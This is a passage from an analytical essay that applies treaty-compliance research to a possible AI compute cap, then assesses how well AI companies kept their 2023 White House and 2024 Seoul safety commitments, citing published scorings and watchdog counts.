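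Some deep agreements have little formal enforcement. At the end of the Cold War, the superpowers agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles and to cut their strategic arsenals substantially. Downs and colleagues accept that these agreements may be real exceptions, but suspect that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it would have disarmed a good deal anyway. This is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done without the agreements.

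Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found that these countries restricted payments less than others. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested whether this was because the commitment constrained them or because countries with little need for restrictions were more likely to accept it, though both could be true. After allowing for this difference between countries, she concluded that the commitment itself had a smaller effect than Simmons had estimated. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then used another method and still found that the commitment constrained governments.

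Downs and colleagues were responding to Chayes and Chayes, who argued more optimistically that states usually intend to keep their treaties. In their view, most apparent breaches happen because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or expertise to comply, or social and economic changes take longer than the treaty allows. If they are right, clearer rules and practical help will often do more good than punishment.

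Chayes and Chayes think nobody can measure compliance across all treaties, since there is no sensible way to weigh the borders Iraq respected against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait, and they do not claim to have proved that compliance is generally high. They also see nothing suspicious in treaties that match states' interests, because governments write treaties to serve those interests, and years of negotiation can change how governments see them.

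Their explanation fits some cases better than others. Ambiguity helps explain the overweight American carriers, and incapacity explains most of the missing reports on CFCs. Neither explains why Italy announced 35,000 tons and built 40,000. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which limits air pollution in Europe and North America, also fits poorly. Its limits were clear and governments had enough time to meet them, but some governments still missed them, and states with greater political capacity did no better.

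Ambiguity would be a serious risk for an AI cap, because developers could honestly disagree about which operations count toward it. Incapacity would be a poor excuse for a company that exceeded the cap. Chayes and Chayes remark that even the poorest state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and any developer can likewise refrain from starting a training run. A government might have a better excuse if it had tried to supervise its companies and failed. Even the United States and West Germany, with all their resources, did not stop their own companies from supplying Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

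Chayes and Chayes also think that a treaty can survive some violations. American drivers routinely exceed interstate speed limits by about ten miles an hour, and the police mostly leave them alone. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that clearly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The parties to an AI cap could tolerate an occasional overrun of one per cent. They could not tolerate even one overrun of unlimited size, because a single model might cause a catastrophe, whereas a single illegal radar did not upset the nuclear balance.

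A limit can also fail even when everyone complies with it. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling convention fully respected its catch quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Similarly, developers could stay within an agreed compute cap and still cross a danger threshold if that threshold is lower than the cap.

### What AI companies promised in 2023

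In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights (the models' parameters), share information about risks, and label AI-generated images and sound. None of the commitments limited how large or capable a model could be.

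Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. The vague wording of the commitments was a major reason for the disagreements.

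The 16 companies scored an average of 53 per cent on their commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another. Only the lower figure fits the paper's other results, because none of the remaining five companies scored above 67 per cent. The companies did next worst at rewarding outsiders who report security flaws, averaging 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

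A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company may, for example, protect its model weights well but prefer not to explain how. But competitors and the public get little assurance from a promise they cannot check. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it.

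High scores call for just as much caution. The companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them did not develop models that produce either, so they could hardly fail. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had commercial reasons to do so anyway, which is the selection problem again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public evidence often does not show whether a company changed its behaviour because of its promise.

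The original text also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. A company that stayed behind the frontier could have signed without promising anything about its existing models. In September the White House extended the commitments to any new model more powerful than the company's own best one.

### What they promised in Seoul

The commitments that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 come closer to a cap. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

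Each company therefore sets its own limit, based on risk rather than compute. This avoids having to agree on one number, but two companies could both keep their promises while accepting very different dangers.

It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories that had. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a separate list, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

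In February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original 16 companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of their promise. This is a stricter test than METR's count, since a company could publish a framework and still fail for leaving something out.

There seems to be no comparable assessment from 2026. California's SB 53 has since made some of the promises legally binding, although developers can still change their frameworks.

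The promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high is much harder to check. An outsider would have to know how dangerous the model was and how well the company's safeguards worked. Anthropic's current policy does not promise to stop in a race with a less careful competitor. This is hard to reconcile with what the company agreed to in Seoul, because the Seoul text makes no exception for competitors. Anthropic could reply that it never agreed to a particular threshold, and that what counts as an intolerable risk depends partly on what others are doing. If every signatory may reason this way, a company can raise its own limit whenever a competitor becomes more reckless and still claim to have kept its promise.
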